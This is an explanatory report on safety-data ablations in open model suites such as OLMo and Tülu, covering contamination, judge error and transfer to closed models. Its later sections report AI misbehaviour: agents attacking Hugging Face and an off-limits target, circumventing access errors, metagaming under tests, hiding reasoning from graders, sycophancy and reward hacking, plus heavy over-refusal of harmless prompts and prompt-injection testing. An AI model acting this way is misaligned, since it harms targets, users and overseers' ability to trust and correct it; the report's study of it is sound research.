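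These results come from very weak models. The checkpoint had seen about 1% of the tokens used to train the finished OLMo 2 1B, and its branches scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing. The three seeds cover SFT, DPO and evaluation, but not the 500-million-token window.

### Choosing between a rerun and a fork

The table compares the cost and repetition of these experiments. The H100-hours marked "est." come from the usual approximation.

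| Experiment | Procedure | Tokens trained per arm | H100-hours per arm | Pretraining runs per arm | Repeated elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia pronouns, 6.9B | Fork | 21 billion | 600 (est.) | 1 | At three other sizes |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9B | Rerun | 550 billion | 15,600 | 1 | Attacks on finished models |
| *Alignment Pretraining*, 6.9B, text added throughout | Rerun | About 555 billion | 20,000 | 1 | Prompt versions |
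| *Alignment Pretraining*, 6.9B, text added at the end | Fork | 1 billion | 30 (est.) | 1 | Prompt versions |
| *Similar Models Learn Differently*, 1B | Fork | 0.5 billion | 2 (est.) | 1 | SFT, DPO and evaluation, three times |

None of these studies ran the changed part of pretraining more than once. The full reruns were not repeated because of the cost. If each run cost as much as one in *Alignment Pretraining*, three runs in each of two arms would come to about $240,000 at $2 per H100-hour. Researchers who need to remove text, and so cannot use a fork, can repeat the experiment with smaller models and then train one pair of large models to see whether the effect is still there. This works only if the small models are capable enough to show the behaviour. For example, if a 1-billion-parameter model knows no virology even without the filter, it can't be used to test the effect of filtering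 virology.

Short forks take little enough compute to repeat. Repeating each of the six windows in *Similar Models Learn Differently* twice more, with the text in a different order, would take roughly 25 H100-hours, plus the post-training. Forking from several independent pretraining runs would be better still, because it also tests whether the effect depends on one checkpoint. For example, a laboratory could take all three of DataDecide's 1B runs for one recipe, fork each with safety text and with web text, and compare the two forks of each run.

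A laboratory can also combine the two procedures. If it wants to add documents, it can use short forks, which take little compute, to find a version that works. It can then fork from a much earlier checkpoint, or rerun pretraining, to test whether the same documents still help when other training data follows them.

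## What the suites leave uncontrolled, and how to check for it

The difference between two arms can be misleading even if both start from the same checkpoint, train for the same number of steps and include several runs. For example, the test prompts may appear in the training data, or the automated judge may misclassify one arm's refusals more often than the other's.

Researchers can eliminate the problems caused by overlapping test prompts, safety examples outside the labelled safety datasets, and training settings chosen to suit the original data. They can usually only measure the judge's errors, side effects on capability and length, and behaviour inherited from other models. If part of the training data is no longer available, they can often only disclose what is missing.

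### Test prompts that overlap with the training data

Popular jailbreaks turn up in both safety datasets and benchmarks. A model trained on a test prompt may refuse it without having learned to refuse similar requests. In a safety-data ablation, only the model given the safety data has trained on these shared prompts, so the overlap makes the data look more effective than they are.

The usual check is to search for shared sequences of words. Chang and colleagues used a test from *Tulu 3* based on 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. They dropped a test prompt if more than half of its tokens fell in 8-grams that it shared with a single user message in the training data. They also searched for exact matches, to catch prompts too short to contain an 8-gram. Many of their prompts came from HarmBench, which inserts harmful requests into jailbreak templates. If one prompt overlapped,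 they dropped every prompt built from that template. These steps removed 240 of 6,532 prompts, nearly all of them from HarmBench's templates.

The 8-gram test sometimes matched a short harmful prompt to a harmless training example, so the researchers lost a few usable prompts. A more serious error is missing a real overlap, which the test will do when a prompt has been paraphrased. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses a search by meaning, which can find paraphrases. It converts text to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. The search covers all of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining and mid-training data. If a test prompt appears once in the pretraining data, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it, so a sample can reveal contamination but cannot rule it out.

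Developers' checks may not cover safety benchmarks. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed training data that matched the benchmarks in their own evaluation suite, and concentrated on mid-training because models seem to memorise most near the end of training. Their first version missed one reading benchmark and mishandled another. A researcher who uses a benchmark outside that suite has to run a new search for matches.

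Later training doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured the traces left in OLMo 2 1B by documents it saw once in mid-training. About 90% of the average effect survived SFT, DPO and two stages of reinforcement learning, although individual documents became harder to identify. If the base model was trained on copies of a test, both arms of a post-training experiment share that contamination, but in a pretraining experiment a filter might remove the copies from only one arm.

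Removing copies still leaves prompts that resemble the training data in style. After SFT, Tülu 3 8B scored 86.7 on WildJailbreak's test prompts, while three finished assistants from other developers scored 50.7 to 65.6. Tülu 3's SFT data include WildJailbreak's training examples, so part of that lead may come from familiarity with this kind of jailbreak. *Tulu 3* defends the benchmark on the grounds that it uses only test-set prompts, which rules out direct copying but not familiarity.

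Testing on a low-overlap subset gives some idea of how much results depend on familiar prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trains detectors of harmful prompts on WildGuardMix and tests them on WildJailbreak. Because both datasets draw on the same collection of conversations, the paper repeats the test on 412 prompts that share little wording with WildGuardMix and use attack strategies absent from it. Scores fell by only 2 to 3 points. A refusal experiment can use the same check, although it tests assistants rather than detectors. If the safety data help on the full benchmark but not on the low-overlap prompts, the model has mostly learned to handle familiar jailbreaks.

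### Safety data outside the safety datasets

Deleting the datasets labelled "safety" rarely removes all the safety training. Walsh and colleagues reused 117,025 SFT prompts in OLMo 2's preference data and list them as a single source, with no breakdown by subject. Some of the reused prompts in the 1B model's version are safety prompts, which is why the 2×2 plan also cleaned the DPO pairs. The overlap is clearer in Olmo 3's recipe. Tice and colleagues list 10,957 SFT examples and another 2,203 DPO pairs from the safety dataset CoCoNot, so removing it only from SFT leaves the DPO pairs in place.

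Safety examples can remain in datasets that aren't labelled as safety data. The "no safety data" arm then keeps refusing after SFT, or partly recovers refusal in DPO, so the comparison underestimates the effect of safety training as a whole. Matching the safety prompts against every later dataset will find many of the remaining examples.

Matching prompts against the safety datasets misses refusals of requests that aren't in those datasets. For instance, Olmo 3's SFT mixture includes 302,406 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably declined some of the requests in them. The researcher can run a refusal classifier over every response in the mixture, read a sample of the flagged responses, and remove the real refusals of harmful requests from the "no safety data" arm.

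Some habits associated with refusals come from data unrelated to safety. Walsh and colleagues noticed that instructions mentioning a knowledge cutoff date tended to occur with answers that began "As an AI language model...", and removed those instructions from the SFT mixture for the 1B and 32B models. A researcher who compares that mixture with the one for the 7B and 13B models could mistake the resulting change in style for a difference in safety training.

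Pretraining text is much harder to clean. A filter for violent or toxic text in a pretraining ablation could also remove stories about dangerous AI, and Tice and colleagues found that such text affects how base models say an AI should behave. The experimenter should measure the share of text about AI in each arm and, if the shares differ, add replacement documents to even them out.

### Settings tuned for the original data

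Developers choose settings such as the learning rate by trying several values on their own data. For OLMo 2 7B, Walsh and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT and five for DPO. They found that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than Llama 3.1 did with a similar recipe. The best rate therefore depends on the model, and it may also depend on the data. An experimenter who changes the data but keeps the published settings is comparing a tuned control with an untuned alternative.

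The changed arm may then do worse generally, on mathematics and instruction following as well as safety. When Walsh and colleagues removed the multilingual examples from OLMo 2's SFT data, its average score fell by about half a point, even though the model isn't meant to be multilingual. They concluded that the mixture was well balanced, but a drop that small could also come from chance or from settings that suited the full mixture better. A half-point loss after removing safety data would be equally hard to interpret.

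Published tuning results may also give little information about safety. Walsh and colleagues report average scores for different DPO learning rates, but those averages exclude the safety score. The safety score fell during DPO at all four model sizes, by 0.9 to 4.0 points, and the published results don't show whether another learning rate would have prevented the fall.

DPO data can also favour the control arm. Some of the responses in OLMo 2's preference pairs were generated by SFT models. A control arm that follows the original recipe is very similar to those models, but an arm with different SFT data may not be. Chang and colleagues avoided an imbalance by applying DPO with the same pairs to models trained from other base models, none of which had generated any of the responses.

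Tuning both arms equally removes most of this bias. The researcher can try the same learning rates in each arm and choose the best by the same rule, using validation prompts kept out of the final test. Trying three rates once each in both arms takes six runs, or roughly 180 H200-hours based on the compute Chang and colleagues report for 1B models. A check that needs less compute is to repeat the comparison once at half the published learning rate and once at double. If the effect keeps its sign and approximate size, tuning is an unlikely explanation. Tuning only the changed arm would bias the result in the other direction, which is a risk whenever researchers test their own method.

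### A judge trained on the same data

WildGuard, the judge in many of these studies, is a version of Mistral 7B trained on WildGuardMix (*WildGuard*, 2024). WildGuardMix is also one of the safety datasets in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The same examples can therefore shape both how a model refuses and what the judge classifies as a refusal. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), GPT-4 labelled the training examples and people labelled the test examples.

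A model trained on WildGuardMix may refuse in words that WildGuard is good at detecting. If the comparison model refuses in different words and WildGuard misses some of those refusals, the effect of the safety data will look too large.

Chang and colleagues checked WildGuard against human labels and found large errors on jailbreak prompts. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of responses from the study's 150 models without seeing WildGuard's labels. They judged that 29.7% of the responses failed to refuse, while WildGuard classified 54.9% as failures. WildGuard caught nearly all the real failures but also counted many refusals as failures. The two researchers often disagreed about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless form of compliance, so the human figure is also uncertain.

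The effect on a comparison depends on whether the judge makes the same errors in both arms. Let v be the true share of responses that fail to refuse, r the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of real refusals that it wrongly counts as failures. Then

measured failure rate = r × v + f × (1 − v)

In that sample, r was 0.98 and f was about 0.37. If both values are the same in each arm, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by r − f, or about 0.61, so a true 10-point difference is measured as about 6 points. If f differs between arms, the judge can create a false difference. For example, if the true failure rate is 30% in both arms but f is 0.37 in one and 0.47 in the other, the measured rates differ by 7 points.

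Such an error could explain part of the drop in failures that Chang and colleagues saw after replacing Tülu 3's safety data. Their human checks covered only models trained on WildGuardMix, so they cannot show how accurately WildGuard judges models trained on the replacement data. If training on the replacement data made refusals blunter, and WildGuard recognises blunter refusals more often, the measured failure rate would fall even if the true rate stayed the same.

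Adding a second automated judge helps somewhat. When WildGuard disagreed with Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier, people sided with Qwen3Guard about 60% of the time. When the two agreed, they were right in 91% to 95% of cases. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a search for ten refusal phrases agreed with WildGuard on 97% to 99% of responses. The safety text's protective effect was 9.3 points when measured by the phrase search and 8.2 when measured by WildGuard. But two judges can make the same mistake, and jailbreaks produce more ambiguous answers than plain harmful requests.

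The better check is to have people label a sample from each arm without knowing which arm a response came from. Chang and colleagues then multiply the measured failure rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged failures that people confirm. This correction lowered their average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. An ablation needs a separate precision estimate for each arm, which requires many labels. If the judge flags half of all responses as failures and people confirm about half of those, labelling 200 flagged responses per arm adds about 2.5 points to the standard error of the corrected difference. Chang and colleagues had only about 16 labelled responses for each data recipe. They found no sign that precision varied between recipes, but say this is not evidence that it was the same.

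### Changes in caution, capability and length

An intervention can improve a safety score by changing something other than the model's ability to recognise harm. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports an example with Tülu 2 7B. After training on all of WildJailbreak, the model complied with 1.7% of harmful jailbreaks and refused 1.6% of harmless prompts written in the same style. After training on only the harmful half, it complied with 0.2% of the harmful jailbreaks but refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts, so someone who measured only successful attacks would have preferred this second model.

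Greater caution is one of the data's effects, so it isn't strictly a confound if the question is what the data do. It becomes one when a paper claims that the data taught the model to recognise harm. The same applies to lost capability, since a model that can no longer write working code will also produce less working malware. Researchers should report changes in caution and capability next to the safety score instead of adjusting for them.

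Response length can change the score even if the model's willingness to comply stays the same. Chang and colleagues stopped each response after 512 tokens, and the phrase search in *Similar Models Learn Differently* covers only the first 300 characters. If an intervention makes the model give a long warning before complying, the harmful part may come after the cut-off. Researchers can compare response lengths across arms and the share of responses that reach the limit, then regenerate a sample with a higher limit. Asking both arms for short answers is less reliable, because OLMo 2 7B became more willing to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

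Discarding responses can also bias a comparison. A weaker arm may produce more of the repetitive answers that Chang and colleagues left out, and dropping them changes which prompts count towards that arm's average. Researchers can check for this with almost no extra work by reporting the share of responses discarded from each arm and recalculating the result with those responses included.

### Behaviour inherited from other models

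Developers of fully open suites still use other developers' models to write and grade much of their data. *Open and Shut*, a newsletter post about what should count as an open model, gives several examples from Olmo's data. Llama's annotations helped select some of the mathematical web pages, Qwen generated some of the mathematics problems, and some reasoning examples came from GPT-4. Researchers can read all of these outputs, but not the training data for Llama, Qwen or GPT-4.

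Walsh and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the responses in OLMo 2's preference data for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They used the response with the highest average grade as the preferred one and drew the rejected one from the rest. Harmlessness was not among the criteria, so any preference for refusing harmful requests had to come from how GPT-4o applied the criteria or from the models that wrote the responses.

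If both arms share these data, inherited behaviour cannot cause a difference between them, although the result may hold only for this set of models. The problem is worse when different models write the data for each arm. Suppose the control arm trains on refusals written by GPT-4, and the changed arm trains on refusals in a new style written by Qwen. Any difference between the arms could then come from the new style or from other behaviour inherited from Qwen. Having one model write the examples for both arms, including any neutral replacements, largely avoids this.

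Where the writers have to differ, researchers can test them directly. Blank and colleagues did so for sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, where a student model's sycophancy rose with the ratio between the rates of the models that wrote its preferred and rejected responses. When many models contribute, they use a weighted average:

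average rate = Σ(nᵢ × sᵢ) / Σnᵢ

Here sᵢ is the sycophancy rate of model i and nᵢ is the number of responses it wrote. The researcher calculates the average once for the preferred responses and once for the rejected ones. Suppose a model with a rate of 20% wrote 60% of the preferred responses and a model with a rate of 5% wrote the rest, for an average of 14%. If the average for the rejected responses is 7%, the preferred responses came from models that are on average twice as sycophantic, even if no single response looks sycophantic.

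This calculation requires a record of which model wrote each response. Blank and colleagues could do it for Olmo 3 but not for Tülu 3, whose preference data don't include that information. The alternative is to keep the prompts and generate new responses with known models, which tests whether the choice of models matters but doesn't show what the original models contributed. Changing the training method is unlikely to help. Blank and colleagues tried six alternatives to DPO that also learn by contrasting good and bad responses, and all six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

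Researchers can do less about the base model. They can repeat a Tülu 3 experiment on another developer's base model to see whether the effect depends on what Llama 3.1 had already learned, but nobody outside Meta can trace what the model learned to its source.

### Data that become unavailable

A complete release may later lose some of its data. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, included Books3, a large collection of pirated books that its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group. The researcher who trained Pythia models on invented brand names used text from the original corpus, but some copies of the Pile leave out Books3. Anyone planning a fork should first obtain the exact files and check that they reproduce Pythia's original training batches.

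Other corpora could face similar problems because the law on training data is unsettled. *Open and Shut* criticises the fact that scanning a purchased paper book for training counts as fair use, while using the same text from an e-book breaks the licence. It describes the rules on training with another model's outputs as even more confusing. Licences have already affected the open recipes. Walsh and colleagues changed which models wrote responses for OLMo 2 because some of those used for Tülu 3 had unsuitable licences, so the two sets of preference data differ for reasons unrelated to performance.

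Missing data are the biggest problem when an experimenter uses the released model as the control. The changed arm then lacks both the text the experimenter removed and the text that is no longer available. Training both arms on the surviving text makes the comparison fair again, but neither arm reproduces the original model, and the experimenter should report what is missing.

Models can also be replaced, and the responses behind a result may not be released. Ai2 retrained OLMo 2's first Instruct models after finding that their tokenizer split text differently from the base models' tokenizer. It relabelled the old versions as previews, so a paper that says only "OLMo 2 Instruct" may refer to either set. Chang and colleagues released their models and WildGuard's labels but not the responses it labelled, so anyone who wants to try another judge has to generate new responses from the released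 weights. Withholding responses to jailbreaks is reasonable, but giving other researchers access on request would let them check WildGuard on the same responses.

### A checklist for judging a published ablation

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the paper has not shown that the intended change caused the effect. The other questions help a reader judge how large the effect is and what it means.

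1. Did both arms start from the same checkpoint and get the same amount of training?
2. Is the effect large compared with the variation between repeated runs of each arm?
3. Did the researchers search every training stage for safety examples, including datasets not labelled as safety data?
4. Did they compare the test prompts with the training data, and does the effect remain on prompts with little overlap?
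5. Did both arms get the same tuning, or does the effect hold at more than one learning rate?
6. Did people check the judge's labels separately for each arm, without knowing which arm they were reading?
7. Does the paper report over-refusal, capability, response length and discarded responses for each arm?
8. Which models wrote and graded the data, and were they the same for both arms?
9. Can other researchers obtain the exact data, model versions and responses, and does the paper say what they cannot obtain?

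## How open recipes differ from closed frontier recipes, and what carries over

Most people use commercial assistants whose developers publish much less about training than Ai2 does. A result from Olmo 3 is useful for those assistants only to the extent that it holds under their recipes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, show how much outsiders can learn about these recipes.

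### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

A system card is a developer's report on a model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dozens of tests but describes the model's data and training in two short paragraphs, plus one on alignment training. The table compares Olmo 3's recipe with what OpenAI discloses in this card and related posts.

| Component | Olmo 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Status for Astra |
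|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 7 and 32 billion parameters; up to 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens | No figures for parameters, tokens or compute | Unknown |
| Pretraining filters | Released data and code | A pipeline that reduces personal information, among other things; unspecified changes to the data for alignment | Partly disclosed |
| Written behavioural principles | Example data teach the behaviour | The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, but not the training examples based on it | Partly disclosed |
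| Human and model feedback | About 260,000 preference pairs, with the models that wrote them | Grading in reinforcement learning and attacks written by other models; no amounts | Partly disclosed |
| Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks | Mathematics, code, instruction following and chat instead | Penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions; no list of tasks | Partly disclosed |
| Rounds of training | SFT, DPO and RLVR, with a checkpoint after each | Reinforcement learning, but not the number or order of rounds | Unknown |
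| Safeguards outside the model | None that a downloader has to keep | Classifiers, monitoring and sandboxes, described in outline | Disclosed |

Where OpenAI discloses a component only partly, it leaves out details an experimenter would need. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues tested two changes to pretraining data, removing text about AI and adding more of it, and got effects of very different sizes. OpenAI may have done either, both or something else. Similarly, the Model Spec tells readers the principles but not who or what wrote the examples that teach them. In Olmo 3's preference data, the choice of writers affected sycophancy even though the responses looked harmless.

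OpenAI has published more about how it thinks reinforcement learning should work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises its 29 September guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI recommends cleaning the training data with both AI agents and manual review, penalising models that exploit their test environments, and tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested. It also advises developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. These are recommendations published 26 days after Astra's release, so they don't establish which practices were used to train Astra.

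Anthropic spreads similar information over several documents. Its Transparency Hub outlines the data, filtering and post-training of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, including training towards a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a type of document that EU law requires, covers Claude Opus 5. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside assessment, gives the general information in that summary 71 out of 100 for transparency. Even a summary with a perfect score would not be enough to retrain the model, because retraining requires the data itself.

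Anthropic and OpenAI give more detail about safeguards outside the model. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes expanded biological safeguards and a safety margin against cyber jailbreaks that is temporarily wider while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring, sandboxes and classifiers that block actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's frontier models in sandboxes without live internet access. An Olmo model has none of these safeguards once someone downloads it, and a safety ablation normally tests the model alone.

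Developers may also run a different recipe from the one they intended. In some reinforcement learning runs for recent OpenAI models, the automated graders could read the models' chains of thought (their written reasoning). Rewarding a model based on its reasoning could teach it to omit incriminating thoughts. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the mistake, and notes that Anthropic accidentally did the same with several models, including Opus 4.6. Outsiders depended on the companies to find and report these errors, whereas Chang and colleagues could work out from OLMo 2's released weights that Ai2 had started SFT from an unexpected checkpoint.

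### The capability gap

OpenAI's safety tests compare Astra with the company's own earlier models, and the summary of Opus 5.5's system card does much the same with Anthropic's, so neither shows how Olmo 3 would compare. On HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 after OpenAI adjusted for length. Anyone could compare Olmo 3 directly with these models by running it on the same test with the same grader and length adjustment.

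The tasks that worry developers give a rougher idea of the gap. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had to consider whether Opus 5.5 could substitute for its own research staff, and concluded that it is still far from doing so. The safety experiments on open suites mostly concern single answers or short conversations, and the weakest models in them could barely follow a prompt.

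The gap depends on how much of the training the researcher needs to change. The largest models in the pretraining-data experiments on fully open suites had 6.9 billion parameters. Post-training experiments went up to 70 billion, because Bhalla and colleagues could use Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. Fully open models with 32 billion parameters exist, and K2-Horizon goes up to 375 billion, but most laboratories can't pretrain several experimental arms at those sizes. A strong new open-weight model therefore narrows the gap for studies of post-training, but not for studies that have to remove text from pretraining.

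### Experiments the developers have published

OpenAI has published at least one training experiment that resembles the ablations on open suites. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) trained a model on realistic scenarios from areas including health, science and education, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The control model received the same amount of training compute, so extra training alone cannot explain the difference between the two models.

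According to The Decoder, the trait data made up only a small share of the ordinary reinforcement learning mixture, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high reward in an unintended way), among other things. Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that the gains extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure.

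Many of the 53 benchmarks measure related behaviours, and all the scores for an arm come from the same training, so one lucky run could raise dozens of scores together. The 44 improvements are therefore weaker evidence for the trait data than 44 improvements on independent benchmarks, which would be extremely unlikely if the data did nothing. Testing on many benchmarks doesn't replace repeating the runs. The result still matters for the question of transfer, because a developer changed one part of a reinforcement learning pipeline and compared it with a matched control.

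OpenAI ran another controlled comparison without changing any weights. It tested four models as agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when to pause and ask the user for approval). In the system card, "base model" means the finished assistant without this policy, not a model before post-training. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data.

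| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Change in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | −12.5 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | −7.8 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | −10.8 | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | −0.4 | 12% |

Because each model's weights stayed the same, the policy is the likely cause of the large drops in the GPT-5.6 models. Astra's drop is small enough that it could be chance, and its rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5% against 4.3%). OpenAI had trained Astra to take care over consequential actions, which may have left the policy with little to add. A prediction for Astra based on the three older models would have been a reduction of about 60%, which is far too high.

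Most of the other results in Astra's system card compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the differences are large. One test gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test equipment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. In a test of whether models respect warnings such as access errors, Sol looked for a way around the restriction 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

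OpenAI built the first test after a July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. It created no training tasks to match that test, though its training did penalise cheating elsewhere. It built the second test after Astra finished training. These details support the claim that Astra's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations, but they do not show which part of the training produced that behaviour. Astra and Sol differ in pretraining data, grading, robustness training and capability, so comparing them has the same problem as comparing any two finished models.

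Anthropic already has a model that could help separate these effects. The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card mentions a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training, which Anthropic compared with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to measure how well it could plan and run a covert influence campaign. Outsiders could estimate the combined effect of the omitted safety training if they had scores for this variant and the finished Opus 5.5 on the same refusal tests. To interpret the estimate, they would also need to know how else the two models' training differed.

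### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test a commercial model's behavior but usually cannot determine what caused it. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page to redirect an agent. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for Sol. An outside firm can repeat such a test on every new model without learning whether the improvement came from adversarial training, better general reasoning or something else.

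Evaluators with early access also work under tight limits. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested Opus 5.5 through an interface for 10 business days, using five tasks, to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

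Ordinary customers can rerun public benchmarks, but their results may not match the developer's. For example, OpenAI ran many of its safety tests without the classifiers that protect the public product. A customer who sees a blocked answer may not know whether the model refused or a classifier intervened. Customers also cannot search the training data for the test prompts, so they have to rely on the developer's claim that the prompts weren't in it.

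Repeating a developer's experiment on an open suite would be a more informative check. Researchers could write scenarios that reward the traits in the Jagadeesh study, mix a small share of them into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and train a control on the same amount of ordinary data. If the gains didn't reproduce, the effect might require a more capable model, but the cause could equally be worse scenarios or a weaker grader. If they did reproduce, that would show that the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's recipe, and outsiders would have a version they could examine in detail.

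### Why findings might carry over

The strongest reason to expect some transfer is that the training methods use the same mathematics at every model size. In DPO, training on a pair whose preferred response complies with a harmful request pushes a model towards compliance, whether it has 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion. OpenAI does not disclose whether it trained Astra with DPO, but this may matter less than it seems, since the six alternatives that Blank and colleagues tried produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

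Several effects, including the fall in refusals after DPO on Olmo 3's preference data, have also appeared in more than one model family and at more than one size. Bhalla and colleagues' reward shaping is the most direct test of one intervention at different scales. It increased refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and on base models from two developers. This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to one small model, though a model with 70 billion parameters may still be much smaller than Astra or Opus 5.5.

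Experiments on open and commercial models have also produced some similar results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text changed how models chose in situations the documents had not covered. The Jagadeesh study found broad improvements from a small share of trait data, added much later in training and by a different method. Both results suggest that a modest amount of data about good behaviour can have wide effects. The studies tested different interventions, so they don't show that the documents from the first study would work in an OpenAI model.

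No one seems to have published an experiment that makes the same change to training data in both a fully open suite and a current commercial model. Such an experiment would largely settle whether the effect of that particular change transfers. Without one, the case for transfer rests on extrapolating from smaller models and on the similarity between open and commercial training methods.

### Where small models are a poor guide

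Some behaviours need abilities that small models lack. To attack the planted target in OpenAI's hacking test, a model has to find and exploit a real weakness. A 7-billion-parameter model might never manage this, with or without safety training, in which case an ablation on that model would provide no evidence about Sol.

The same applies to behaviour that emerges when many agents run for a long time. OpenAI examined a sample of Sol's reasoning in that hacking test and found that 43% of the attempts included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for Astra. Refusal benchmarks cannot detect this because they give a model one request and grade one answer.

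*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. If a developer's tests of its own model can miss such failures, tests of a small open model are even less likely to reveal them. OpenAI's experience is evidence that old tests don't cover new behaviour, but it doesn't show that safety training that worked on the old behaviour had stopped working.

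More capable models may also respond differently to being tested. OpenAI studied "metagaming", its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario the model is in, and saw it increase across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model could behave well only because it is thinking about how it will be graded. A dataset that makes a 1-billion-parameter model refuse more might make a more capable model better at recognising refusal tests, and both changes could produce the same score.

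One limitation Anthropic lists for its risk assessment is that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. A trend fitted to several small models cannot rule out such a change, no matter how well it fits them.

Commercial post-training is a further difficulty because outsiders don't know whether it is a small share of total training, as it was for Olmo 3 Think 32B, or a much larger one. This matters because later training can weaken earlier effects, as when SFT and DPO reduced the benefit of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents. The kind of reinforcement learning also matters, since the safety of the RL-Zero models depended heavily on their training tasks. Without a list of the tasks used for Astra, nobody can say which RL-Zero model is the best guide to it.

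Safeguards outside the model can reduce how much a training improvement found in an experiment benefits users. OpenAI combines trained refusals with safety classifiers and later detection of misuse. Suppose a new dataset cuts the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 20% to 10%, and a classifier blocks 90% of harmful answers in either case. The share of harmful requests whose answers reach users then falls from 2% to 1%. The relative reduction is the same, but the absolute reduction is one percentage point instead of ten. If the classifier already catches the cases that the dataset fixes, the benefit is smaller still.

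### Transfer of a method, a direction and a size

A method can carry over even when the result doesn't. Anthropic or OpenAI could rank its own preference pairs, remove the suspicious ones and retrain, just as researchers did with OLMo 2. Its data needn't contain the same bad pairs, because the procedure looks for bad pairs in whatever data it is given. The developer can then check whether the ranking worked by comparing the result with a control in which pairs were removed at random. This is the safest kind of transfer. It is also where open suites are most obviously useful, because researchers can use them to find out cheaply which methods fail. For example, the activation ranking that helped with harmful requests did nothing for sycophancy in Olmo 3.

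The direction of an effect carries over less reliably, and how well it does depends largely on how the researcher describes the finding. DPO increased sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B Instruct but not in the original Tülu 3 8B. Blank and colleagues' retraining experiments on both fit a more specific claim, that DPO increases sycophancy when more sycophantic models wrote the preferred responses. A developer can apply this claim to its own data by measuring the sycophancy of the models that wrote its preferred responses. Findings about a named training stage are much less useful for predicting effects in closed recipes, which may use the same stage with entirely different data.

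Effect sizes are the least likely to carry over, since they vary a great deal even among small open models. The benefit of Chang and colleagues' replacement safety data varied widely between pretraining recipes, and harmful requests with a formatting instruction succeeded more than three times as often on OLMo 2 32B as on the 7B model. OpenAI's confirmation policy had a much smaller effect on Astra than on its three predecessors. If a dataset halves harmful answers on Olmo 3, a developer has good reason to try it, but no basis for assuming the same reduction in a risk assessment of its own model.

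To measure how an intervention's effect size changes between models, a developer could test the intervention on Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and one of its own models, each with a matched control and, where possible, repeated runs. Outsiders could repeat the Olmo runs. For its own model, the developer could publish only the scores with and without the intervention and the variation between runs, which would reveal little about the rest of its recipe.
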